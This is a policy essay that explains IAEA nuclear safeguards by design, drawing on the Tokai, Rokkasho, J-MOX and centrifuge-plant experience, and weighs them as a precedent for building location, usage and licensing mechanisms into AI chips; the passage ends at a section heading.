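# Safeguards by design in nuclear facilities as a precedent for governance built into AI chips

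## What does it mean to design safeguards into a nuclear facility?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not use civil nuclear material and facilities to make weapons. Safeguards by design means taking the needs of IAEA inspectors into account while engineers are still designing a facility or planning changes to one. The practice goes back to the late 1970s in some Canadian-designed reactors and to the late 1980s in a large Japanese reprocessing plant. Policy researchers have more recently proposed building comparable features into the chips that train and run AI models. These features would show where a chip is, report how its owner uses it, or stop it from doing certain work. How far the nuclear experience supports those proposals depends on what the nuclear features do, which depends on what inspectors are trying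 to find out.

### What inspectors check

The IAEA has an obvious interest in buildings that are quick to inspect, because its staff is small for the work it does. It has 192 states under safeguards (Madden, *Viewpoint*, 2026). In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). According to the IAEA's 2024 brochure on safeguards, it had a core group of over 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and the quantity of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 37 per cent since 2010.

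Verification begins with a declaration. The state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds, where the material is and how its facilities are laid out, and inspectors test the declaration against what they find. The brochure likens the accounting part to the audit of a bank. For accounting purposes a facility consists of one or more material balance areas, zones for which it is possible to determine everything that enters, leaves and remains. For each area and each period the sum is simple:

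material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

In an ordinary power reactor, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero, because the fuel comes in discrete assemblies that inspectors can count and identify. In a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, every measurement carries an error, so the two amounts almost never match exactly. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain.

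Inspectors rarely measure everything. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* explained to designers in 2014 that inspectors often pick items at random and choose their methods according to the deception they want to rule out. Noticing that a container is short by a small fraction takes a much more precise instrument than spotting a dummy fuel assembly.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals, which show whether someone has opened a container or hatch, and cameras, which record what moved. If neither gives cause for concern, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. Safeguards specialists call this maintaining continuity of knowledge. Some instruments run unattended, and in 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 facilities remotely.

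Inspectors also check the building itself. During construction they may photograph the formwork before workers pour the concrete, and later they walk through the plant with detailed plans, looking for anything the plans leave out. They also determine the plant's maximum capacity, because a plant that can process more than its owner declares could be used for undeclared work.

### What a state agrees to

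A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the IAEA's model text for these agreements. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its own territory and anywhere else under its control. It must keep a national system of accounting for that material, give the IAEA information about the material and the facility features relevant to safeguarding it, and enable inspectors to do their work.

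In turn, the IAEA must avoid undue interference in the running of facilities, protect commercial secrets and ask for no more information than it needs. If a state regards a design as especially sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents on the state's premises and leave them there.

Safeguards under the model text aim to detect any diversion of "significant quantities" of material in a timely way, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The text does not guarantee that diversion will be impossible. It also allows a state to take material out of safeguards while the material is used for non-explosive military purposes, such as naval propulsion.

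In 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, which exposed a further limit of safeguards. They had worked tolerably well on declared material but could do little about anything else. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and 142 states had it in force by mid-2024. The 2024 review covered 137 states that had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. According to a table from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Any scheme of built-in verification has the same limit, because a camera in a declared plant cannot reveal an undeclared one.

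Nuclear-weapon states stand apart. The NPT reserves that status for the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty does not require them to have safeguards agreements at all, as the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, points out. All five have signed voluntary offers, under which they put forward certain civilian facilities and the IAEA selects some of them. In 2024 it applied safeguards at just ten facilities across the five countries. These agreements have their uses: the IAEA safeguards large amounts of British plutonium this way, and it can seal a shipment before the material leaves for a non-nuclear-weapon state. But they are a long way from comprehensive inspection. (India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have narrower agreements covering specified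 items.)

### The definition, and what it leaves voluntary

The IAEA's 2014 reactor guide defines safeguards by design as "including international safeguards considerations throughout all phases of a nuclear facility life cycle", from the first concept to decommissioning. The stated purposes are to avoid expensive retrofits and to make safeguards more effective and less work for the operator, the state and the agency. The guide describes the process as "a dialogue, not a set of specifications".

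The IAEA calls safeguards by design a "voluntary best practice" that neither adds to nor changes existing requirements. Those requirements fall on the state, which, under a rule dating from 1992, must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorise a facility. Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues note in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* that designers and vendors have no such legal obligation, although it is usually a company, sometimes in another country, that decides where the walls and cable ducts go. Much of the later history of safeguards by design concerns attempts to close this gap between the state's duty and the designer's decisions.

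The practice of safeguards by design predates the term. *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) traces it to the CANDU, a Canadian reactor that operators refuel while it is running. Inspectors cannot wait for a shutdown to count the fuel, so from the late 1970s Canadian researchers helped develop monitors that register fuel as it leaves the core, and these became part of the standard design. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan followed a decade later. The IAEA took up the general concept at a workshop in 2008 and issued the first guide in the series, *International Safeguards in Nuclear Facility Design and Construction*, in 2013, followed by guides for particular kinds of facility.

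### Doors, routes and cable ducts

Most of the measures in the guidance are ordinary building work, starting with the paths that nuclear material can take. If a designer limits the number of openings large enough for fuel to pass through, inspectors have fewer places to seal or watch. In *Development of IAEA High Level Guidelines for Designers and Operators*, Sevini, Peerani and colleagues describe how an inspector studies a layout by tracing the material's normal route through the plant, then every other route by which someone might remove it unseen. The inspectorate and the designer then try to eliminate those other routes or reduce the risk they pose. It also helps if cameras and sensors can distinguish a routine fuel transfer from other work with the same crane.

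Sevini and colleagues, of the European Commission and the IAEA, also want inspectors to know from the start of design the final boundaries of each area where nuclear material is accounted for (a "material balance area"), because those boundaries determine where the measuring points go. The operator and the IAEA can draw their boundaries differently, but checking is simpler when they match.

Safeguards instruments also need floor space, lighting, a power supply that keeps working during an outage, and a secure data line. Their cables have to cross thick containment walls, and it is far easier to leave a hole for them than to drill one later. Whitlock lists wall brackets, conduits, instrument cabinets and points where a seal will fit as typical accommodations. He describes adding them as a minor change early in design but a significant expense once the design is final.

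The requirements for a spent-fuel pond, for example, are very specific. Inspectors check used fuel by looking for Cerenkov light, a faint glow that the fuel produces under water, and they need to view each assembly from directly above. The reactor guide therefore recommends storage in a single layer with nothing overhanging it, clear water, lamps whose spectrum does not mask the glow, and a cooling system that does not stir up the water near the fuel. A designer can provide all of this fairly cheaply while the pond is still being designed, but rearranging a full pond is harder.

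Designers often do not know which instruments the IAEA will install. The guide recommends describing needs in general terms at first (a camera will need light wherever it is placed) and leaving some flexibility in the design, because detector electronics change a good deal over the life of a reactor.

### Easy to verify, hard to misuse

Designers can make a nuclear facility easy to verify, which specialists call safeguardability, and hard to misuse, which they call proliferation resistance. *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009) quotes the IAEA's definition of proliferation resistance as a characteristic that "impedes the diversion or undeclared production of nuclear material" or the misuse of technology. The two properties are different, and a facility can have either one without the other. Discussions of nuclear design often conflate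 them, which is understandable because they overlap. Bjornard and colleagues count effective safeguards among the things that contribute to proliferation resistance, and Whitlock groups layouts that make diversion technically difficult with layouts that make seals easier to apply.

Whitlock's *Safeguards by Design* gives general readers the example of a store for spent fuel. If the designer has planned for seals, an inspector can confirm with little disruption that nobody has opened a container since the last visit. The seals make the store easy to verify, but they don't stop the owner from cutting them and removing the fuel with the same equipment that put it in.

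Some small reactors have a sealed core that runs for many years without refuelling. According to the reactor guide, restricted access to such a core makes misuse and diversion much more difficult. But the sealed vessel also keeps out inspectors, who need access to the core for its yearly inventory. Some of these reactors are cooled by liquid metal, which prevents inspectors from seeing the fuel by ordinary optical means even when the vessel is open.

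The difference between verification and physical barriers matters most when a state decides to break the rules. Verification works through detection, so someone has to act on what inspectors find. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, states that safeguards cannot keep a state from stockpiling material in a civil programme and then withdrawing from safeguards to make weapons. The IAEA cannot itself compel a state to comply and can only refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council. A physical barrier works without a Security Council decision for as long as it holds, but by itself it gives outsiders no evidence of whether anyone is trying to get past it.

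### The same distinction in AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of the chip, its enclosure or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the device) that verifies or enforces a rule about where or how someone uses the chip. Similar features are already common in consumer and commercial hardware. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and Google's remote checks on the integrity of chips in its data centres.

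Some proposals in the CNAS paper would help others verify where chips are and how they are used. In location verification, a chip exchanges a signal with servers at known places, and the time this takes sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. In usage reporting, the hardware would attest to facts such as how much computation went into a model, without exposing the code or the data. Other proposals would restrict what chips can do. A bandwidth limit would cap the size of training clusters by letting only a certain number of chips communicate at high speed. Under offline licensing, a chip would use up a licence as it computes, and would slow down or stop when the licence runs out.

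As with reactors, a chip can have features that reveal misuse without having features that prevent it, or the reverse. A smuggled chip can keep computing even if its signal shows that it is in a prohibited country. A bandwidth limit may make a chip useless for training the largest models without revealing where the chip is.

The parallel has at least two weak points. A sealed reactor vessel is physically fixed, whereas CNAS envisages bandwidth limits that the exporter can update after the sale, which would leave a foreign party with some control over the equipment. Nuclear safeguards also rest on agreements that the inspected states signed, while most of the chip proposals start from American export controls aimed at China, with international agreements as a possible later use. The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states, so the nuclear record of comprehensive inspection comes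 almost entirely from other countries.

Three tests apply to built-in features in both fields. The first is cost, which includes the feature's effect on the price and performance of a plant or chip, how much more it would cost as a retrofit, and who pays. The second is resistance to tampering. The inspected party usually has the equipment in its own building, and CNAS concedes that commercial hardware mechanisms normally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The third is acceptance by operators and by the host state, where the facility or chips are located. CNAS's cautionary example is the Clipper chip, a security device from the US National Security Agency with a back door through which officials could read private data.

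## Did building verification into the Rokkasho plant work?

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Once the fuel is liquid, inspectors have to follow it through tanks and pipes in shielded cells, many of which nobody can enter after the plant starts up. Japan has built two such plants under IAEA safeguards. At Tokai, the IAEA added much of its equipment after construction. At Rokkasho, in the north of the main island, it began planning safeguards six years before construction. The comparison is imperfect because Rokkasho is eight times larger and has never operated commercially. But it shows which problems an early start can solve.

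### Tokai, where safeguards came late

The Tokai plant opened in 1978 and could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year. In those days a state had to describe a new facility to the IAEA only six months before it opened. By then, as Ehinger and Johnson point out in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009), the building already stood, and any equipment that inspectors wanted had to go in as a retrofit. (Michael Ehinger worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States; Shirley Johnson had spent 25 years at the IAEA.)

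In 1987 the IAEA introduced an improvement plan for Tokai, which ran for about ten years. The plan began with 28 needs, and in 1995 the IAEA consolidated those that remained into 11 tasks. The problems arose because the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and had had little or no say in its early design. Nobody had made safeguards a priority in building or running the plant. Early retrofits had been either unusable or inadequate.

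Some equipment added to Tokai later did work. The plant's original tank gauges could not send data to a computer, so it needed new ones, and Ehinger and Johnson consider the resulting record of tank levels very valuable despite its limits. But they describe laying data lines through a finished plant as nearly impossible. Inspectors also wanted a system that would take samples unattended, but adding one would have been too intrusive and too expensive. Whenever the plant was running, the IAEA kept an inspector there for all three daily shifts, and it sent more for the monthly inventory.

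Better accounting also took years to introduce. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator and inspectors calculate the material balance every few days or weeks, using measurements of the plutonium still inside the process. Specialists began studying the method at Tokai in 1978, but the IAEA did not use it until 1991. Even then, the agency lacked reliable figures for the errors in the operator's measurements.

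### Planning for Rokkasho

In the 1980s Japan decided to build a plant at Rokkasho that would process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. When the IAEA started work on it in 1987, its only precedents were Tokai and a smaller German plant, and other governments wondered whether the agency could safeguard a plant so large. In an interview with Cohen in *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, Johnson recalled that Japan responded to these political concerns by setting up an international forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing). Between 1988 and 1992, LASCAR brought together more than 50 specialists from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Commission and the IAEA.

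LASCAR recommended that the operator submit design information early, that instruments run unattended and send their data to computers, and that inspectors have an on-site laboratory. It preferred separate instruments for inspectors but accepted that a shortage of money and space would force them to share some with the operator. According to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010), the forum influenced the plant somewhat and the IAEA's plans for inspecting it much more.

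The IAEA opened a project office for the plant in 1991, before construction began in 1993. The office had five heads in 15 years, which probably hurt continuity, but the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), lent it an expert who worked with the team in Vienna. By the final stage, the team had about 35 members.

Much of their work was checking the plant during construction. The IAEA judged slightly fewer than 100 of the hundreds of vessels in the design relevant to safeguards, and it took part in calibrating them. To calibrate a vessel, engineers add measured amounts of liquid and record the gauge reading after each one, so that a later reading will give the volume. The IAEA relied on JNFL's data for the least important vessels. Inspectors watched at least one calibration run for the more important vessels and three for the most important.

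The work was slow, and the engineers often set up their equipment inside cells that the operator later closed for good, so future checks will have to use other pipes, under different conditions. Ehinger and Johnson therefore recommend that designers install permanent calibration equipment from the start. Inspectors also traced critical pipes, and the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy developed a laser scanner for this work that records the shape of a cell and everything in it. A second scan would reveal any change, but in 2009 the scanner still needed modification before anyone could take it back into contaminated areas.

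### Following plutonium through the plant

The finished plant has more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras for safeguards. Most run without an inspector present. The main ones, which Ehinger and Johnson describe, cover the process from the arrival of used fuel to the storage of the product.

Fuel arrives in casks, which the operator unloads under water. Underwater cameras confirm that each cask leaves empty. Detectors in the unloading canals measure neutrons and gamma rays as a fuel assembly passes, and are positioned to show which way it is moving. Used fuel emits both, whereas other reactor parts that pass through the canals emit only gamma rays, so the detectors can tell them apart. Twelve more cameras overlook the storage ponds.

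A crane then carries the fuel to a machine that cuts it into short pieces. Units that combine a camera with radiation detectors are mounted through the cell walls and record the fuel's passage. Other cameras can read the number on each assembly. Acid dissolves the fuel in the cut pieces, leaving behind the metal cladding with traces of plutonium in it. To estimate those traces, instruments count neutrons from curium, another element in used fuel, and inspectors calculate the plutonium from the ratio of the two elements in the dissolved fuel. In 2009, specialists were still debating whether the ratio is the same in the cladding.

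The solution flows into the input accountability tank, where the operator makes the first high-accuracy measurement of how much plutonium has entered the process. Narrow tubes reach down into the liquid, and air bubbles out of their lower ends. The deeper and denser the liquid, the more pressure the air needs to escape:

pressure = density × gravitational acceleration × depth

The pressures in two tubes that end at different heights give the density of the liquid. The density and one of the pressures then give the level, and the tank's calibration converts the level into a volume. On the 12 most important vessels, the IAEA and the Japanese inspectorate have their own precision gauges, which achieved an uncertainty of ±0.05 per cent in volume during commissioning. For another 80, they take a copy of the signal from JNFL's gauges.

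Inspectors calculate how much plutonium a tank holds by multiplying the volume of solution by its plutonium concentration, which they measure from a sample. At one of 23 sampling benches, a needle draws solution into a vial with the air removed. The vial travels in a small container through pneumatic pipes, at 20 metres a second, to a laboratory that the IAEA and Japanese inspectors share. Because JNFL owns the sampling system, the inspectorates installed their own detectors along the pipes. The detectors time each trip, which helps confirm that the vial came from the right bench and that nobody diverted it on the way. With the shared laboratory, the IAEA gets results sooner and does not have to ship dried samples to Austria.

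Software compares the tank readings with the pattern each routine operation should produce. When solution moves between tanks, the software also checks whether the volume that left one matches the volume that reached the other.

At the end of the process, the plant turns the separated material into mixed-oxide (MOX) powder, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides that can go into new fuel. The powder passes through glove boxes, which are sealed workspaces surrounded by 142 neutron detectors. During commissioning, staff put known amounts of plutonium into the boxes to calibrate these detectors. Filled canisters go into a shielded chamber that weighs them and measures their contents, and more detectors and cameras cover the corridors to the store. Inspectors can stop tracking plutonium once it is practically irretrievable, so one of the waste instruments checks that the most radioactive residue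 has turned to glass.

All this data goes to a central computer system. Johnson told Cohen that the system would replace four or five inspectors once the plant was in full operation.

### What went wrong despite the early start

The IAEA received preliminary design information very early but could do little with it. Japan had chosen a French design similar to the plant at La Hague. Johnson described the design to Cohen as "pretty much cast in stone", and JNFL's contracts made changes very difficult. The IAEA was not ready to ask for many changes anyway, because it could not yet state its requirements in detail and was unsure how it would safeguard the plant at all. Johnson and Ehinger regard this as partly inevitable in a project with no precedent. The same thing could easily happen with AI chips, because a designer can leave room for verification only if somebody has decided what to verify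 before the chip goes into production.

JNFL had built an exact copy of the input accountability tank at a demonstration facility to learn how it would behave, but this preparation missed one fault. The real tank had sheaths around its measuring tubes to hold them steady while the liquid was mixing. During commissioning, before any radioactive material had entered the plant, staff discovered that air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. JNFL cut the sheaths away at the IAEA's request, which took a great deal of time and money. The job would have been far harder if the tank had already held radioactive solution.

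The IAEA started designing the central computer system much too late, and JNFL then had to change both the format of its declarations and the way it sent them. Johnson and Ehinger call the experience "costly and frustrating" for everyone involved and the results less than optimal. Most of the shared instruments also arrived with little or no way to prove that their data were genuine, and adding this later raised the cost significantly.

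JNFL's sampling system also proved poorly suited to inspection. It can draw from only a few vessels at once and needs a schedule well in advance, whereas inspectors want random samples at short notice. They cannot take enough samples for a proper monthly check, so the IAEA devised a less demanding one that takes place about every ten days. Inspectors also have more cameras than they would like. Reviewing the pictures takes a lot of time, and a simpler automatic device might have been enough in some places.

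Rokkasho therefore repeated part of Tokai's history. Early planning worked best for the parts that had to fit into the building, such as the laboratory, detectors in cell walls and gauges on tanks. In the interview with Cohen, Johnson said that no one could have retrofitted the monitoring of volume, flow and concentration. The software and data protection came late and needed expensive corrections, although engineers can usually change these more easily than concrete.

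Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from people who worked on the project. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL* (2016) presents the project as a success and credits the close cooperation between the three parties. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues, who wrote it, have an obvious interest in that verdict, but the two earlier reports by Johnson and Ehinger are frank about the failures, which makes their account of what worked easier to believe.

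### How much plutonium could go missing unnoticed?

The most serious criticism of Rokkasho is that it would process so much plutonium that even a small percentage error in measurement could hide the loss of enough for a weapon. Better instruments can only partly solve this problem. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites an industry estimate that the plant would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity. The IAEA sets the significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kilograms. Before the plant started its tests, Greenpeace argued in *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* that safeguards there could not detect the diversion of tens of kilograms a year, enough for several weapons.

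Suppose that the error in the annual balance is 1 per cent of throughput. (This is a round number for illustration, not a measurement from Rokkasho.)

0.01 × 6,600 kg = 66 kg

Sixty-six kilograms is about eight significant quantities. If it is one standard deviation, measurement error alone would produce a larger apparent gain or loss in about one year in three. Inspectors cannot raise the alarm each time. For them to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or nearly 220 kilograms.

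To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with the same confidence, inspectors would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms, which is less than 0.04 per cent of annual throughput. The best tank gauges at Rokkasho have an uncertainty of 0.05 per cent in volume alone, and measuring the concentration adds more. Random errors partly cancel out over many batches, but calibration errors don't, because they affect every batch in the same direction.

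More frequent balances help detect a sudden diversion. If the plant ran evenly all year, about 180 kilograms of plutonium would pass through it every ten days, and a 1 per cent error would be 1.8 kilograms. Inspectors could then detect a single loss of about 6 kilograms, if they could also accurately measure the plutonium still in the pipes and columns, which is difficult. But a state could take 220 grams every ten days. Each removal would be far smaller than the error, and the state would have 8 kilograms after a year.

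The plant's own safeguards planners had reached much the same conclusion. Johnson and Ehinger write that LASCAR recognised that the available measurements were too insensitive and unreliable to detect the diversion of a significant quantity from a commercial plant in time. The disagreement was about whether other measures could make up for these shortcomings.

### Does process monitoring close the gap?

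The IAEA responded by centring its approach on continuous monitoring of the process. To divert plutonium, a state has to move it out of the declared process, perhaps through a pipe or in a waste container. This should change something inspectors record, such as the level in a tank, the time a transfer takes or the radiation in a corridor. So inspectors check whether each operation matches the operator's declaration, as well as whether the totals add up. They also track neptunium, another element in the fuel, because a change in where it ends up could mean the operator is running the process differently. Inspectors make random visits at short notice as well.

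This makes cheating much harder than it would be if a state had to fool only the accountants. A state that takes 220 grams at a time may go undetected in the annual balance, but it must still do so about 36 times without causing an odd reading, or falsify several instruments so that their records agree.

The monitoring has gaps, however. The tank gauges measure volume and density but not plutonium concentration, so in principle someone could replace some of the solution with another liquid of the same density, and only a sample would reveal the change. Monitoring also depends on knowing where the pipes go, and inspectors could not verify every relevant feature of the design. Neither of the reports by Johnson and Ehinger gives a probability that the monitoring would detect a diversion of 8 kilograms. They describe the benefit as "added assurance", which is reasonable but a weaker claim than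 a measured detection rate. The IAEA can say that a diversion would probably look strange to a trained inspector, but how strange depends on the method of diversion and on whether the instrument readings can be trusted.

Monitoring also does nothing about the plutonium that stays where it should. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) points out that stockpiles of such material greatly shorten the time a state needs to make weapons. According to Suzuki's *Rokkasho Redux*, Japan already had 10.5 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and 36.7 tonnes in Europe. At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate several more tonnes every year.

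### A plant that has yet to open

None of these systems has been through a year of commercial operation. JNFL originally planned to finish the plant in 1997. From 2006 to 2008 it ran tests with used fuel, which exposed problems in turning the waste into glass. It then had to meet the stricter safety rules that followed the Fukushima accident of 2011. Suzuki, a longstanding critic of the project, also blames JNFL's lack of expertise, the mixture of technologies from different companies, weak oversight and a system under which electricity customers pay for the delays. He does not mention safeguards among the causes.

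By May 2026 JNFL had postponed completion 27 times. The official deadline was still the end of March 2027, but the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, said completion would "definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). In June JNFL finished explaining its design to the safety regulator, more than six months late. It needed another three or four months to prepare an amended application, and the review had no end date, the newspaper 埼玉新聞 (Saitama Shimbun) reported in *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026). A month later, a national energy agency official told the governor that completion might slip, the Saitama Shimbun reported.

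*New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) summarises JNFL's January 2026 schedule. Even on that schedule, the plant would process only 70 tonnes of fuel in its first half-year and would not reach 400 tonnes a year, half its capacity, until the 2030 fiscal year. The IAEA will therefore have to wait some time to learn how its approach performs at the scale that worried LASCAR.

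### What the IAEA did differently at J-MOX

On the same site, JNFL is building J-MOX, a factory that will turn powder from the Rokkasho plant into fuel assemblies. The IAEA set up a safeguards project for J-MOX in 2005, as soon as it received the first design information, and construction did not begin until 2010. *J-MOX Project*, a paper by Chew, Emmer and colleagues at the IAEA, the Japanese safeguards authority and JNFL, describes several attempts to avoid repeating the Rokkasho plant's problems.

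The main one is a joint technical committee, which dates from early 2006. The committee must approve the requirements for each shared instrument or program before design work continues, and later the designs and test results. It treats the instruments as parts of a single system and favours standard components, so that equipment from different suppliers will work together. More recently, JNFL has given the IAEA virtual tours of planned rooms, so that both sides can agree on where detectors will go before construction. Several instruments are improved versions of ones that inspectors already use at an older Japanese fuel plant.

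J-MOX will have more than 20 unattended measurement systems and more than 50 cameras. The factory will be fully automated, so the instruments have to work with its machinery without obstructing it. The detectors that will measure plutonium in the glove boxes belong to JNFL, and even after so much preparation, the IAEA was still working out how to take a copy of their signal that it could trust.

J-MOX has also been delayed, and early planning makes the effects of delay worse. Construction stopped in 2011, a few months after it began, and work on the main building did not restart until September 2022. The IAEA originally budgeted for a factory that would open in 2012, and it has had to revise the safeguards approach it first drafted in 2006. It cannot install its equipment until the safety regulator gives approval. Chew and colleagues warn that equipment may deteriorate in storage and software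 may be out of date by the time the factory opens. The IAEA can send spare cameras to other facilities and buy new ones later, but a detector made to fit one factory's glove boxes will be harder to use elsewhere.

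## How can inspectors check an enrichment plant without learning its secrets?

People can walk among the machines in an enrichment plant, which they cannot do in most of a reprocessing plant. But the owner does not want outsiders to study the machines, and governments are just as cautious because the design could help another country make a weapon. Verifying AI chips would create a similar conflict, since chip designers and AI companies also have secrets to protect.

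### One hall, two possible products

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. To raise the share, the operator turns uranium hexafluoride into gas and feeds it from steel cylinders into centrifuges. These spin so fast that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, moves towards the wall. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so the operator connects many of them in groups called cascades. Enriched gas (the product) and depleted gas (the tails) flow through separate pipes into cylinders.

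The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains that gas centrifuges can produce both low-enriched uranium for power reactors and highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. A centrifuge looks the same in either case. The difference is in how the pipes connect the cascades and what gas is inside them, so inspectors focus mainly on the pipes.

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists three kinds of cheating that inspectors have to detect. A state could divert declared uranium, enrich undeclared uranium, or enrich uranium beyond the declared level. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the IAEA's detection targets. Inspectors should detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium within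 a year, and the production and diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month.

Inspectors can detect diversion of declared uranium largely by checking cylinders. They aim to have every cylinder that enters or leaves the plant available for checking, and they verify a random sample of at least 20 per cent of the flow. At some plants the operator also records each cylinder movement in an electronic "mailbox", where no one can alter the entry, and then keeps the cylinder on site for an agreed time. Inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare the entries with the cylinders.

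But the accounts for the declared cylinders would still balance if someone brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it and took it away by another route. To rule that out, inspectors have to look inside the halls.

Plant owners had good reason to object to inspectors seeing their centrifuges. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. An inspector who learned how the machines worked could, in principle, also spread the technology that safeguards were supposed to contain.

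### The argument over access

Urenco, which is owned by British, Dutch and German interests, has an enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. When IAEA inspectors first asked to enter the centrifuge halls there, the operator refused. Inspectors could work outside the halls, a former IAEA inspector recalled in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, part of an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), but they could not then give assurance that the plant was enriching uranium only as far as declared. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), such disputes had delayed a standard approach to centrifuge plants for more than a decade.

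In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. The countries were Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They reached their conclusion after two and a half years, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984).

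An American paper for the project from April 1981 shows how many compromises were conceivable. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, took as their example a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of purpose, instrument, location and way of using the instrument. After discarding those that seemed irrelevant, ineffective or impracticable, they had 84, which they grouped into ten strategies. These are some of them:

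| Strategy | How often inspectors would go inside |
|---|---|
| Inspectors carry portable detectors through the cascades | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors take measurements from the overhead crane | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed detectors among the cascades | Quarterly to yearly |
| Detectors stand on the roof or look through ports in the wall | Rarely or never in normal use |
| Plant staff install the detectors or carry them round | Rarely or never in normal use |

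If plant staff carried the detectors, inspectors would need to know that each reading came from the right place. Gordon and colleagues proposed devices that would exchange encrypted messages with the detector to confirm its location, much as some proposals would confirm the location of an AI chip. They considered this the most technically difficult approach and thought it might not be feasible. They rejected the simpler idea of giving an employee a video camera, because the plant would control the camera and could misrepresent what it was filming. Nobody had yet established whether any of the ten strategies would work.

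The project settled on a less technical solution, officially called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors would enter the halls themselves, but only occasionally and without advance notice.

### Two hours' notice

Durst and colleagues report that inspectors typically make between four and 14 of these visits a year, at times the state cannot predict. Inspectors notify the national authorities and expect to be in the hall within two hours. That gives staff enough time to put away sensitive parts or cover an instrument display, but it should not be enough to disguise a major change to the pipework.

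Once inside, inspectors compare what they see with albums of reference photographs. They look for new pipes between cascades and for equipment that could feed in or remove gas. They can also measure the enrichment of gas through the wall of a pipe and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The albums contain sensitive information, so they stay at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities.

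Inspectors do not need to examine the rotors, bearings or other internal parts of a centrifuge, which are hidden by its casing. States also restrict some useful measures in the cascade halls. They generally forbid permanent cameras there and seldom let inspectors take gas samples from the cascades, although the IAEA's criteria provide for such sampling. Some countries do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, which makes surprise inspections more predictable.

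Good design makes these visits easier for both sides. Durst and colleagues recommend that designers run the pipes overhead in plain view, or under hatches that inspectors can open, and label them by colour. An inspector should be able to walk the hall from end to end and find no concealed space next to it. The IAEA guide suggests fixed inspection routes that pass the pipes while keeping the sensitive equipment out of sight. It accepts curtains or covers only if keeping inspectors away from a particular spot would not protect the secret. (Brazil later insisted on screens around its centrifuges.)

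### Agreement without a common purpose

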